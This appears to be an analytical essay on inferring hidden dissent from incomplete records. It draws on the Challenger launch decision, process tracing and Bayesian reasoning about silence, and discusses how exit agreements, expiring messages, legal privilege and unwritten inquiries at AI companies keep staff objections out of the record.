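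During the break, the engineer Arnold Thompson sketched the joint on a pad in front of the managers. His colleague Roger Boisjoly showed them photographs from earlier flights. Both testified that they had objected strongly, and Boisjoly said each stopped when he could not get through. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision, and according to Boisjoly nobody polled the engineers. When the line reopened, Kilminster recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered.

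The political scientist James C. Scott called what subordinates say in front of the powerful the "public transcript" and what they say out of their hearing the "hidden transcript". A recording of the open line between Thiokol and NASA would have contained a firm objection, half an hour of silence and then a recommendation that no one opposed. Thiokol's managers heard the argument that took place during the silence, but NASA did not, so the same words can belong to the public transcript for one authority and the hidden transcript for another.

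McDonald, who was in Florida, fits the contrast less well. Hardy took McDonald's one remark on the open line as support for launching, but during the break McDonald argued to Mulloy in person that the launch should be delayed. Ebeling had started the discussion that afternoon but did not confront the managers that night. According to the Online Ethics Center, he said in 1996 that he should have done more.

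The objection went little further up the hierarchy. Around midnight Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager, about rough seas in the booster recovery area. He did not mention the O-ring argument, which he considered resolved at his own level. At about 5 a.m. he and Reinartz told William Lucas, Marshall's director, that Thiokol had raised a concern and that the two sides had settled it. Aldrich, the launch director, the head of the Kennedy Space Center and NASA's head of space flight all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The O-ring problems were also missing from the readiness paperwork, which was several inches thick.

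Witnesses on both sides agree that Thiokol's engineers first advised against the launch. Mulloy and Hardy had reasons to play this down, so their agreement is stronger evidence than another engineer's would be. Thiokol also had some influence over its witnesses. According to GlobalSpec, Boisjoly reported that the company's managers and lawyers had advised engineers to answer only yes or no.

The number of objectors is less certain than the names of the leading ones. William Rogers, who chaired the Commission, said Thiokol's engineers opposed the flight "almost to a man". In *Theorizing disaster*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004) counts 15 working engineers on the call and notes that the Commission took public testimony only from the seven who opposed launching. Boisjoly testified that no engineer in the Utah room spoke in favour. Vaughan's and Boisjoly's accounts can both be true if the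 engineers who favoured the launch kept quiet or were at another site.

### Why the managers overruled them

The Commission concluded that Thiokol's management reversed itself at Marshall's urging, against its engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. The managers gave other reasons. Mason said that NASA's comments had made little difference to him, and that the group had discussed tests in which O-rings still sealed with large pieces cut out of them. Lund said that Thiokol normally had to prove a flight was safe, but that night felt it had to prove the booster would fail, and couldn't. Boisjoly described the same change in what Thiokol had to prove. These explanations overlap, since a customer can apply pressure by changing what its contractor has to prove.

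For the years before the launch, the dispute is about whether managers knew they were breaking the rules. Vaughan initially believed, from the Commission's report, that they did, and she planned to use NASA as a case of organisational misconduct. She worked through a collection of more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and about 9,000 pages of interview transcripts. In the thirteenth month, she checked three of the most controversial violations against NASA's procedures and found that the managers had followed the rules.

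Commission members misunderstood the word "waive". In 1985, after serious O-ring damage, NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters, and Mulloy waived it before each later flight. Commission members took this to mean he had ignored an order not to fly. Vaughan found that a launch constraint required an extra review, and that a waiver was a signed document granting an exception after that review. Similarly, the phrase "acceptable risk" on booster charts astonished Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, but it also appeared on charts for other shuttle parts. Vaughan read along the grain by learning how NASA used its own forms before deciding what they proved.

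The rules were inadequate even when people followed them. The Commission also found that no system required every level of management to consider the waivers, and Aldrich had not known about them.

Vaughan attributes the *Challenger* launch decision to what she calls the normalization of deviance, rather than to deliberate rule-breaking. After a flight, engineers would find O-ring damage, treat it as a possible danger, analyse it and judge the risk acceptable. When the next flights returned safely, that judgment became a precedent for accepting further damage. Managers and engineers made these judgments together, and the engineers who opposed the launch had drawn up the earlier risk assessments themselves. Staff had cut a day-long technical argument to two pages and ten minutes by the time it reached the top review.

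Vaughan's reading has weak points too. The Commission reported that Leon Ray, a Marshall engineer, had called the joint design "unacceptable" in 1977. Vaughan found that the Commission had misread his memo, which described making "no change" as unacceptable and listed possible fixes. But *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in NASA's published history of Marshall, records that by early 1979 Ray and his superior were calling the design "completely unacceptable", so the early dissent was real.

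Vaughan also reads the word "catastrophe" in a 1985 memo by Boisjoly as a routine label for the effects of a part's failure. NASA applied that label to more than 700 shuttle parts. But the memo also expresses his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight, which does not read like standard wording. A reader who has learned an institution's vocabulary can mistake a real warning for routine language.

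The Marshall history agrees with Vaughan that the managers believed the joints were safe, and says the investigators interpreted earlier events in light of what happened later. NASA had an interest in that conclusion. The Commission had only three months to finish, and Vaughan says its members searched the files by keyword, which separated documents from their context.

Vaughan sent her draft to the NASA and Thiokol people she had interviewed. Only Boisjoly objected to her interpretation, telling her, "You make us sound like puppets." The others' acceptance modestly supports her interpretation, because an account of honest error was kinder to most of them than the Commission's had been. The files can document years of accepted damage, but the only evidence of why four managers changed their recommendation during the half-hour they were on mute is what the people in the room said afterwards.

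## How much can be inferred from silence?

How much a missing objection reveals depends on how likely a real objection was to leave a trace. When a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed with launching *Challenger*, nobody spoke up, but that silence was poor evidence of agreement because the engineers who objected were sitting with the managers who had just overruled them. A secret ballot with no objections would have been much better evidence.

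Political scientists deal with this problem in process tracing, which means testing rival explanations of one event by looking for the traces each would have left.

### The four standard tests

Ricks and Liu (2018), in *Process-Tracing Research Designs*, advise researchers to write down the rival explanations, a timeline and the evidence they expect before they collect anything. Ricks and Liu sort evidence into four types, taken from the political scientist Stephen Van Evera, that differ in how much finding the evidence strengthens a claim and how much failing to find it weakens the claim.

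In the hypothetical case below, a researcher wants to check the claim that an AI company's safety lead, who ran a model's tests for dangerous uses, objected before the company released the model.

| Test | Hypothetical evidence | If it turns up | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | Emails show that the safety lead knew about the release in advance | The claim survives but gains little, since most of the staff knew | If she demonstrably did not know, the claim fails |
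| Smoking gun | She wrote to the chief executive two days before the release, asking him to hold the model back because criminals could misuse it | The claim is very probably true | The claim loses little, since she may have objected aloud |
| Straw in the wind | She left the company a month later | The claim gains a little, since people leave for many reasons | The claim loses a little |
| Doubly decisive | A complete recording of the only conversation she had about the release contains an objection | The claim is true | If the complete recording contains no objection, the claim is false |

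Outsiders who search a company's files for an objection are usually looking for a smoking gun, evidence that would strongly support the claim that someone objected but whose absence does little to weaken it. A common mistake is to treat the search as a hoop test, which the claim fails if no memo turns up. That would be reasonable only if people at the company who objected nearly always did so in writing and the company kept and released what they wrote. Doubly decisive evidence, which would settle the question either way, is rare, and Ricks and Liu warn that most of what researchers gather is straw in the wind, too weak to confirm a claim or rule it out.

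The tests are better at establishing that something happened than why it happened. Wang (2026) points out in *Process Tracing and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case* that an event can leave records, whereas a claim that one event caused another is partly a claim about what would have happened otherwise. Wang's partial solution is to examine the details of the outcome, because different causes tend to produce different versions of it. Suppose the invented company had delayed its release by two weeks. If the safety lead's objection caused the delay, the company probably spent those weeks on further tests or safeguards. If the billing page caused it, the safeguards probably stayed the same.

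### Why a trace might be missing

Historians call a conclusion drawn from missing evidence an argument from silence. Duncan (2012), in *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus*, quotes three conditions for such an argument that John Lange compiled from historians' handbooks in 1966. There must be a surviving document that doesn't mention the event, its author must have intended to list every event of that kind, and the event must be one that the author could not have overlooked.

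A system card usually fails the second condition, because developers don't write it to list the staff who disagreed. Committee minutes with a required heading for objections would come closer to meeting it. Lange considered an argument from silence suggestive but never conclusive, even when it meets all three conditions.

Duncan's title refers to a Sherlock Holmes story in which a guard dog does not bark on the night a racehorse disappears, and Holmes infers that the dog knew the thief. Duncan notes that Holmes never checked whether someone had drugged the dog, as someone had drugged the stable boy, or whether the witnesses had missed the barking. A researcher studying the invented company should likewise check whether the safety lead had a chance to speak and whether anyone was taking notes.

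The strength of the inference also depends on whether anyone has looked for objections. Duncan cites the philosopher Christopher Stephens, who argues that absence of evidence is evidence of absence after an active search. An investigator who has read all of the safety lead's email for the month before the release and found no objection has some evidence that the lead didn't object. A journalist who simply hasn't heard of an objection has much less.

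*Process Tracing and the Problem of Missing Data* (Gonzalez-Ocantos and LaPorte 2021) recommends asking how the people who might have created the evidence decided whether to leave traces of their actions and motives. A researcher can then judge whether the missing evidence counts against a theory or would be expected if the theory were true.

A safety lead's motive for objecting can affect how much an empty file tells us. If she wanted protection from blame in case the model caused harm, she would have wanted a written record, so an empty file counts against her having objected for this reason. If she wanted to change the chief executive's mind without embarrassing him, she would probably have telephoned, so an empty file is no surprise.

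Gonzalez-Ocantos and LaPorte offer two further remedies. One is to test the theory's assumptions about motives with evidence from outside the case. The researcher could ask the invented company's staff how they had raised concerns about earlier releases. If most of them had telephoned, it would be more plausible that the safety lead did too, but the interviews wouldn't show that she did. The other remedy is to specify the status of each step in the causal chain. The researcher might state that documents show that the safety lead knew about the release and that the chief executive later added a safeguard, but that the phone call between the two events is an assumption.

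These remedies can explain a gap in the records, but they don't make the gap evidence of an objection. The file would be empty whether the safety lead objected by telephone or never objected, so an empty file doesn't prove a hidden objection.

Interviews can fill some gaps. Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo (2024), in *Aligning Interviewing with Process Tracing*, argue that researchers should choose interviewees for what they are in a position to know, and that an article with more than 600 interviews doesn't necessarily have better evidence than one with 35. At the invented company, an assistant who sat in on the chief executive's calls could provide better evidence than fifty engineers who heard about the dispute later. They also recommend asking about rival explanations, partly so that researchers don't mistake an absence of evidence for evidence of absence. If an interviewer asks only about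 safety, she may hear nothing about a commercial quarrel because she didn't ask about one.

### Putting numbers on a missing objection

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, apply it to the study of single events in its odds form, which in slightly simplified notation is

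P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = P(H₁) / P(H₂) × P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)

Here H₁ is the claim that the safety lead objected, H₂ is the claim that she did not, and E is the evidence. P(E | H₁) is the probability of the evidence if H₁ is true. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under the other. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by this ratio. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives a probability, so odds of 4 correspond to 4/5, or 80%.

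Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a company's safety lead objected. A court then releases the company's files, and they contain no objection from her. How far the researcher should lower the estimate depends on the disclosure rate, which is the chance that an objection would have appeared in those files if the safety lead had made one.

If the disclosure rate is 20%, there was an 80% chance of finding nothing even if she objected. If she did not object, finding nothing was certain, leaving aside forgeries and misreadings. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.8. Starting from even odds that she objected, the new odds are 0.8, and the probability is 0.8/1.8, or 44%. If the disclosure rate is 90%, the likelihood ratio is 0.1, and the probability falls to 0.1/1.1, or 9%.

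Private opposition is even harder to rule out. In the earlier invented example, only one private objection in ten became public. At that rate, an empty file would lower the probability that a given employee was privately opposed from 50% to 47%.

Unlike an ordinary silence, a gap in a set of records can raise the probability that someone objected. Suppose a company has notes from every weekly safety meeting except the last one before a release. If it would remove the notes 30% of the time after an objection, but would lose them by accident only 5% of the time otherwise, the likelihood ratio is 0.30/0.05 = 6. An initial 50% probability that someone objected then rises to 86%. This calculation depends on knowing that the notes usually survive, so it wouldn't apply to a company that rarely keeps them.

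Fairfield and Charman prefer to give likelihood ratios in decibels, the unit of loudness, because people judge many intensities by ratio. The weight of evidence in decibels is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. They cite the statistician I. J. Good, who thought one decibel was about the smallest change in belief a person could reliably quantify. Finding no objection shifts the odds by almost exactly one decibel if the disclosure rate is 20%, and by ten decibels if it is 90%.

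On this scale the four standard tests differ only in degree, and Fairfield and Charman consider the labels unnecessary. They cite an example of a "smoking gun" from Andrew Bennett, another political scientist, with a likelihood ratio of 4, or about six decibels. They call that salient but not decisive, and suggest reserving "decisive" for about 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000.

The ratio also depends on the rival explanation. Fairfield studied a 2005 reform in Chile that abolished a tax subsidy for the rich. She argued that the right-wing opposition gave way because the president had publicly challenged it over inequality during an election campaign. Members of the governing coalition told her that the right had blocked the same measure several times before. She and Charman judged this testimony about 1,000 times more probable under her explanation than under the theory that Chile's political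 institutions encouraged consensus, because those institutions had not changed since the right blocked the measure. But they judged it only about twice as probable under her explanation as under the theory that the right's wealthy supporters now had less to lose.

A missing memo may be good evidence that someone didn't object in writing but nearly worthless as evidence that they didn't object aloud. A researcher estimating whether someone objected at all is averaging over both kinds of objection, and should state how common she thinks each kind is.

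### When two reports are really one

Suppose that after finding the empty files, the researcher finds two newspaper reports that the safety lead did object. To keep the arithmetic simple, the researcher starts again at 50% and assumes that each report is four times as probable if she objected as if she did not. If the reports are independent, the ratios can be multiplied, so the odds that she objected rise from 1:1 to 4:1 with the first report and to 16:1 with the second, which is a probability of 94%.

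If the second newspaper just repeated the first, its report would have appeared whether or not the first was right. Once the researcher knows about the first report, the second has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the odds stay at 4 to 1 and the probability at 80%. A third newspaper that copied the second would not change them either.

Many real cases fall between these extremes. For example, the second reporter may have spoken to one new person who had discussed the matter with the first reporter's source. If the second report then has a ratio of 2, given the first, the odds are 8 to 1 and the probability is 89%.

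Fairfield and Charman describe a similar problem, in which an informant tells a researcher a story in December and the researcher later finds a newspaper article from May with the same story. The interview can't have influenced the earlier article, but the informant may have read it. Fairfield and Charman treated statements by Chile's former president and a finance ministry official as a single piece of evidence because the two had probably discussed the reform and reached a shared view of it.

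Counting publications, or even people, is a poor way to judge whether accounts are independent. Reporters may identify sources only as "people familiar with the matter", and two articles with that phrase could rest on the same person. Five members of one team who met every day after a release may have settled on a common version of events without anyone lying. A reader can instead look for details that one account has and the other lacks, and for sources with opposing interests.

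Fairfield and Charman also recommend defining the evidence as "this source stated X" and asking how probable the statement would be under each explanation. This helps in weighing denials. If the invented company would deny an objection whether or not anyone had raised one, the denial has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should barely change anyone's mind. An admission from the same spokesperson would be strong evidence, because the company has little reason to make one falsely.

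### When the disclosure rate is uncertain

Outsiders rarely know the disclosure rate, and people disagree about the starting probability. The table shows, for several combinations of the two, the probability that the safety lead objected, given that a search found nothing.

| Starting probability | Disclosure rate 20% | Disclosure rate 50% | Disclosure rate 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 11% | 2% |
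| 50% | 44% | 33% | 9% |
| 80% | 76% | 67% | 29% |

If 20% of objections are disclosed, silence should barely change the researcher's estimate of whether anyone objected. If 90% are disclosed, even a researcher who began fairly confident that someone objected should think it unlikely after finding no record of it. Studies of courts and central banks have measured hidden disagreement there, which is a reason not to start with an estimate near zero.

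If the researcher thinks disclosure rates of 20% and 90% are equally likely, she can use their average, 55%, for a single search. The chance of finding nothing if the safety lead objected is then 45%, so an empty file lowers the probability of an objection from 50% to 31%. This is higher than 27%, the midpoint between the answers for the two rates (44% and 9%), because an empty file is also evidence for the lower disclosure rate, which gives the 44% answer more weight.

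A second set of records without an objection is less informative than it seems. Suppose the court released only emails at first and the chat messages later, and neither contains an objection. Treating the two searches as independent, each with a 55% chance of revealing an objection if one existed, would put the probability that someone objected at 17%. But if the same unknown rate applies to both, because the company either preserves and releases such material or doesn't, the correct figure is 25%. Ten sets of records from one company can all lack objections for the same reason, just as ten newspaper reports can all rely on one source.

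Researchers can sometimes estimate the disclosure rate. If interviews establish that staff objected on ten occasions, and three of those objections appear in the files, a first estimate is 30%. This is probably too high for quieter objections, since the objections people remember in interviews are likely to be the ones that were also written down.

It is usually best to report a range. The researcher could write that, starting from even odds, the probability of an objection is between 9% and 44%, depending on whether the company's files would have captured a spoken complaint. A reader who knows more about the company's record-keeping can then narrow the range. The range does not justify concluding that the safety lead almost certainly supported the release.

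### Do the numbers add anything?

The obvious objection is that nobody has measured these probabilities. Duncan makes this point about arguments from silence, noting that Bayes' theorem can't produce numbers without numbers to put in. He concludes that such arguments depend on an expert's judgement and on whether the audience accepts the expert's authority. Zaks's *Updating Bayesian(s)* (2020) critiques the use of Bayes' rule in process tracing more broadly.

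Fairfield and Charman concede much of this. They write that quantification may disguise the ambiguity of ordinary words "with false precision". They think using a range doesn't solve the problem, because its endpoints are arbitrary too. They also found the method laborious. Their analysis of the Chilean reform was longer than the article in which Fairfield first presented the case, even though that article also covered three others.

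Weak evidence can make the false precision worse. Suppose a researcher finds five weak clues, such as a resignation, a cancelled meeting and a change of job title, and gives each a likelihood ratio of 2. If the clues are independent, the combined ratio is 32, and the probability rises from 50% to 97%. If the true ratios are only 1.2, the probability rises to just 71%, and nobody could tell 1.2 from 2 by intuition. Fairfield and Charman warn that natural scientists trust an accumulation of noisy data only when they understand the sources of error, and that social scientists rarely do.

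Mixed motives are another difficulty because the calculation only works with mutually exclusive explanations. The safety lead may have feared misuse and also resented the team that built the model. For a comparable problem, Fairfield and Charman propose five graded explanations, from "predominantly" one motive through an even mixture to "predominantly" the other. They admit that the exact boundaries between grades are hard to define.

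*Understanding Bayesianism* (Bennett, Charman and Fairfield, 2021) answers the recent criticism with a more favourable view of the method and clarifies what mutually exclusive explanations require. Fairfield and Charman had earlier defended the method by arguing that explicit numbers help people see where they disagree. Two historians who read the same empty file differently may have started from different probabilities or disagree about how often the company's staff put objections in writing. Further research could settle the second disagreement.

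Judgements without numbers rely on the same assumptions as numerical estimates. A historian who writes that the files contain no objection, "so she evidently supported the release", has assumed a very high disclosure rate and ruled out private opposition. One who dismisses the empty files has assumed a rate near zero. Neither has stated the assumption, so readers can't easily challenge it.

This reply justifies doing the calculation, but not trusting the result to the nearest percentage point. The numbers are most useful for checking whether a conclusion holds under different assumptions. As Fairfield and Charman themselves say, scholars can also make their assumptions explicit without using numbers.

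### A scale for reporting conclusions

Most readers will see only the conclusion, so its wording should show what kind of support it has. The five grades below do this without giving a probability, and are illustrated with examples from the *Challenger* case.

| Grade | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Documented | A contemporaneous record establishes the claim, and its author was in a position to know | A Thiokol vice president signed a recommendation to launch |
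| Corroborated | At least two sources that don't depend on each other support the claim | Thiokol's engineers first advised against launching, as witnesses on both sides agreed |
| Inferred | No source states the claim directly, but the evidence fits it better than its named rivals | Judging from the fax alone, somebody had raised the cold as a problem before Thiokol sent it |
| Alleged | One source states the claim, and nobody has independently confirmed it | Thiokol's managers and lawyers told engineers to answer the inquiry only yes or no |
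| Unknown | There is no evidence, or the evidence fits the rival explanations about equally well | How many engineers on the call privately favoured launching |

The grades describe the type of support, so a higher grade doesn't always mean a claim is more likely to be true. A careful inference from several good documents may be more likely to be true than an allegation from a witness with a grudge. An authentic document can also be wrong. The Thiokol fax, for example, may misstate the managers' reasons.

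Each claim needs its own grade. For Sam Altman's removal as OpenAI's chief executive in 2023, for example, a researcher should grade claims about who wanted him out separately from claims about whether safety was the reason. A single grade for the whole story would make the weaker claims seem better supported than they are.

A court's finding that an employee failed to prove she objected does not prove that she kept quiet. Tuzet (2015), writing about legal argument, distinguishes using an absence of evidence to work out what is true from using it to decide what a court should treat as true. If the employee has the burden of proof and fails to meet it, the court may proceed as if she never objected. A historian who has no other evidence should grade the objection as alleged if the employee testified to it.

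Silence alone can support a grade of "inferred" at most, and only if an objection would probably have surfaced. Otherwise the grade should be "unknown". Anyone who has read all the released files can document that they contain no objection from the safety lead. Inferring that the safety lead did not object also requires an estimate of the disclosure rate.

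## What keeps dissent out of AI developers' records?

Contracts, message settings, lawyers and the fear of lawsuits can all lower the disclosure rate at an AI developer. They also keep some kinds of objections out of the record more often than others. A researcher who knows which of them affected a decision can estimate what kinds of objections are missing and how many.

### Exit agreements

A non-disparagement clause forbids a current or former employee to criticise the company, while a confidentiality clause protects particular information. A former employee bound only by a confidentiality clause may call a release reckless as long as she gives away no secrets. A non-disparagement clause would forbid her to say this, even if every fact behind her opinion is public.

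In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from disclosing confidential information or disparaging the company. It also barred them from mentioning that the agreement existed. Employees received much of their pay as equity, and anyone who refused to sign could lose equity that had already vested, meaning that it already belonged to them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

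Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Piper then published company documents from 2023 that gave OpenAI this power and bore Altman's signature. The signature doesn't prove that he had read the clause. OpenAI may also never have used the power, but a threat can keep people quiet even if no one carries it out.

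Later that month OpenAI removed the clause from its standard exit paperwork. It told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released them from their promise not to criticise the company, unless the promise was mutual.

Anthropic had used non-disparagement clauses too, by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this in July 2024. He said Anthropic had never tied the clauses to vested equity, was removing them, and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns. In October 2024 the company promised in its safety framework that any future non-disparagement clause would leave people free to raise safety concerns and to disclose the clause.

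Individual severance agreements are private, so the number of people still bound by such terms in 2026 is unknown. OpenAI's release left the two-way clauses in force. Neither company's promise removed the duty of confidentiality, although whistleblower law can protect some disclosures.

Non-disparagement clauses block criticism but allow praise, so they make a company's former staff look more content than they are. Critics who went public under OpenAI's old terms had to risk a large sum, so they may have had stronger views or more savings than colleagues who signed. Because the agreement was also secret, a journalist who got no answer from a former employee could not tell whether the employee had no complaints or was barred from voicing them.

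The silence of OpenAI's former staff before May 2024 is therefore weak evidence that they agreed with its decisions. Their silence since then is somewhat stronger evidence, but people who still own part of a company have a financial reason not to damage it.

### Messages that expire

Many chat programs can delete messages automatically after a day or a week. American companies are generally allowed to do this until they can reasonably expect a lawsuit, at which point they must preserve whatever is relevant to it.

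Courts have examined this practice most fully in a case against Google. The company's internal chat program deleted most one-to-one messages after 24 hours unless someone switched the history setting on. When the games company Epic and others sued over Google's app store, Google had to preserve the records of several hundred employees, but it let each of them decide which chats to save. After hearing witnesses, Judge James Donato ruled in March 2023 that Google had failed to take reasonable steps to preserve chats and had meant to keep evidence from its opponents. Employees had moved sensitive conversations into chats with the history switched off. By the time of the ruling, Google had begun to save chats automatically for employees whose records it had to preserve.

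Donato later told the jury it could infer that the lost messages would have hurt Google's case. Two other judges, Amit Mehta in 2024 and Leonie Brinkema in 2025, criticised Google's record-keeping in cases about search and advertising, but imposed no penalty for it because they found against Google on other evidence.

A historian can't draw the inference that Donato allowed the jury to draw, because it is a legal remedy for the side deprived of the evidence, and nobody knows what the messages said. The three cases concerned competition rather than AI safety, but they are still good evidence of what employees do when they can choose between a permanent record and a temporary one.

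In February 2026, OpenAI told a Texas court that Elon Musk's company xAI was destroying evidence relevant to a competition lawsuit that xAI had brought against OpenAI and Apple (OpenAI, 2026). The main evidence was a sworn statement by a former chief financial officer of xAI, who worked there from April to July 2025. He said disappearing messages were the default way to communicate inside the company and that Musk set their messages to delete within a week. He could not recall anyone telling him to preserve documents, although xAI was already suing OpenAI in another case.

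The witness now works for OpenAI, which was seeking an order against xAI. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accuses Musk's xAI of systematic evidence destruction in antitrust case*, OpenAI also wanted a neutral forensic inspector to investigate. xAI had denied using self-deleting messages for business relevant to the case, but OpenAI says xAI claimed only that it was not currently aware of any. In 2022, in the lawsuit over Musk's purchase of Twitter, a Delaware judge found that people around Musk had probably let relevant messages delete themselves. That finding makes the allegation more plausible, but it predates xAI and can't confirm what happened there, so the claim about xAI's practice is best graded as alleged.

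According to the former officer's statement, the more sensitive the information was, the sooner executives' messages about it vanished. This matters especially for reconstructing dissent because sensitive messages would be underrepresented in what survives. Suppose staff at an invented company send 100 messages about a release, 80 routine and 20 sensitive. If 90% of the routine messages survive but only 10% of the sensitive ones, a researcher will find 72 routine messages and two sensitive ones. The share of sensitive messages will have fallen from 20% of the original conversation to less than 3% of the surviving record.

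Expiring messages make a decision look less contested than it was, even when the surviving archive is large. Objectors use them as well as management. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, did so when he sent directors memos criticising Altman.

### Copying in the lawyers

Legal privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers from courts and the public. It exists so that clients can describe their problems frankly and get sound advice. In the United States it covers requests for legal advice and the advice itself, so adding a lawyer's name to an ordinary business email does not make the email privileged.

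Employees can still try to shield messages by copying in lawyers. In his 2024 ruling on Google's search business, Judge Amit Mehta described training that told employees to copy lawyers into messages about sensitive commercial agreements and ask them for advice. Google's outside lawyers initially withheld tens of thousands of records as privileged, then decided after a second review that the records were not privileged.

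OpenAI lost a similar argument in a copyright lawsuit brought by authors and news publishers, who wanted to know why it had deleted material from Library Genesis, an online collection of pirated books. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025) reported that Magistrate Judge Ona Wang had rejected OpenAI's confidentiality claims over most of the disputed emails and chat messages because those messages did not qualify as legal advice. A request for OpenAI's messages with its lawyers was still pending.

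The court later granted that request too. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary of the ruling, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), the court found that OpenAI had waived its privilege over communications with in-house lawyers about the reasons for the deletion. A company can waive privilege by, for example, using its lawyers' advice in its defense.

Privilege is most likely to hide an objection that someone treated as a legal problem. If one engineer tells the legal department that a release may break a law, and another tells a manager that the safety tests are too short, a court is more likely to see the second message. The surviving record may therefore make the dispute look purely technical. In American lawsuits, a party that withholds a privileged document must normally list it, usually with the date and the people involved. Such a list can show that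 an engineer wrote to a lawyer two days before a release, but not what the engineer wrote.

### An inquiry without a written report

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023 and agreed to take him back four days later. The reconstituted board then ordered a review of what had happened. Two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, oversaw the review and chose the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it (OpenAI, 2023).

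The public result was an announcement in March 2024 with a short summary of findings. OpenAI said WilmerHale had examined more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with members of the former board. WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust between the board and Altman, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

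Some news coverage at the time assumed a longer document existed. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) said lawyers had submitted a report that OpenAI did not publish, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) attributed the findings to "a report". OpenAI's own announcement mentions no report and says WilmerHale "briefed" the committee several times.

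In an April 2026 New Yorker investigation of Sam Altman, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz found that WilmerHale had produced no written report on its OpenAI inquiry. In the interview *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Farrow said that many legal experts found this extraordinary and that it shocked many people at OpenAI. He contrasted it with the firm's investigations of Enron and WorldCom, which led to hundreds of published pages. Those were listed companies that had collapsed amid accounting fraud, so the comparison doesn't show that OpenAI's case called for a long report.

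The New Yorker also reported that lawyers and a director maintained no written report was necessary. The committee had to decide whether Altman should stay, and it could do that after hearing the lawyers in person. A report might also have leaked or become a target in later lawsuits. People acting in good faith could have decided against a written report for these reasons.

Whatever the reason, outsiders lost the part of the inquiry that would have been most useful for reconstructing dissent. In a written report, investigators can attribute claims to witnesses, show where witnesses contradicted one another and explain how they chose between the accounts. The summary gives one conclusion about safety without the evidence for it. Readers can't tell whether every witness agreed that safety played no part, or some disagreed and the lawyers found them less convincing. They also can't tell what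 WilmerHale counted as a concern about "product safety".

An unwritten report is harder to recover than an unpublished one, because no court can order a company to hand over a document that never existed. A court can still order OpenAI to produce the documents that WilmerHale examined, which existed before the review, if they are relevant to a case and not privileged. The interviews are more likely to be lost, since lawyers can usually keep their own notes from being disclosed and the witnesses' memories fade.

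### When a warning becomes evidence

A written objection can hurt the company that receives it. In a negligence case, the injured person has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care against a harm it could have foreseen. If someone predicted the harm in a memo, the memo is strong evidence that the company did foresee it. Knowledge also matters in other areas of law, such as American copyright law, where the maximum statutory damages rise from $30,000 to $150,000 per work if the infringement was wilful. This is one reason plaintiffs ask for internal messages about legal risk.

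Companies have told employees to consider legal liability when they write. In 2008, when regulators were examining a planned advertising deal between Google and Yahoo, Google executives sent staff a memo that cited the company's legal troubles and asked them to think twice before writing to one another about "hot topics". The memo also announced that internal chats would be off the record by default. It shows that Google encouraged self-censorship because of liability, but not how many employees complied or what they would otherwise have written.

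Homewood and colleagues expect fear of liability to remain a problem even when an AI developer invites a third party to review whether it follows its safety framework. A finding that staff knew of a possible harm and the company did not respond properly could help establish negligence in a later lawsuit. Employees may also worry that speaking to a reviewer would breach their confidentiality agreements.

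Money can also discourage dissent without any threat from management. Homewood and colleagues cite a study in which people were willing to act dishonestly as a group when they shared a reward, and suggest that a model's release or a rise in the company's value might be such a reward. An engineer who reports a serious problem just before a share sale could cost her colleagues a lot of money, and because they would know it, she may fear their reaction more than her manager's.

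The evidence comes mostly from auditing and other industries, so it suggests that AI staff have reasons to hold back but doesn't show how often they do. Homewood and colleagues propose interviews that staff can trust to be anonymous, protection for whistleblowers and a clear explanation of what confidentiality agreements allow. These measures reduce the fear of punishment more than the fear of harming the company, because an anonymous warning can still prove that the company knew about the problem.

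Liability probably softens the wording of objections as well as reducing their number. It may also skew the record towards concerns that the company dealt with, because a warning filed with the safeguard adopted in response makes the company look careful, while an unanswered warning makes it look negligent. If managers and lawyers act on that difference, the surviving record will overstate how often objections succeeded.

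A company may want dissent recorded as proof that it considered the risk. Employees also have reason to write down their objections if they want protection from blame, so the best-documented objectors may be those who already expected to need a defence.

### Legitimate reasons for secrecy

An objection to a release may contain details that would be dangerous to publish, such as exactly how to get round a safeguard or where the company's computer security is weak. Showing it to a few trusted outsiders is also risky. Homewood and colleagues cite research that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services discovered a faulty setting during a security review and later used it to reach customer data at the bank Capital One.

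Courts are cautious about trade secrets and limit discovery to what a case needs. In the Texas lawsuit between xAI and OpenAI, the judge refused to make OpenAI hand over its source code. According to the ruling, quoted in MacTech's *OpenAI has accused Elon Musk’s xAI of using messaging apps to destroy* (2026), xAI would first have had to try to get the information it needed without the code.

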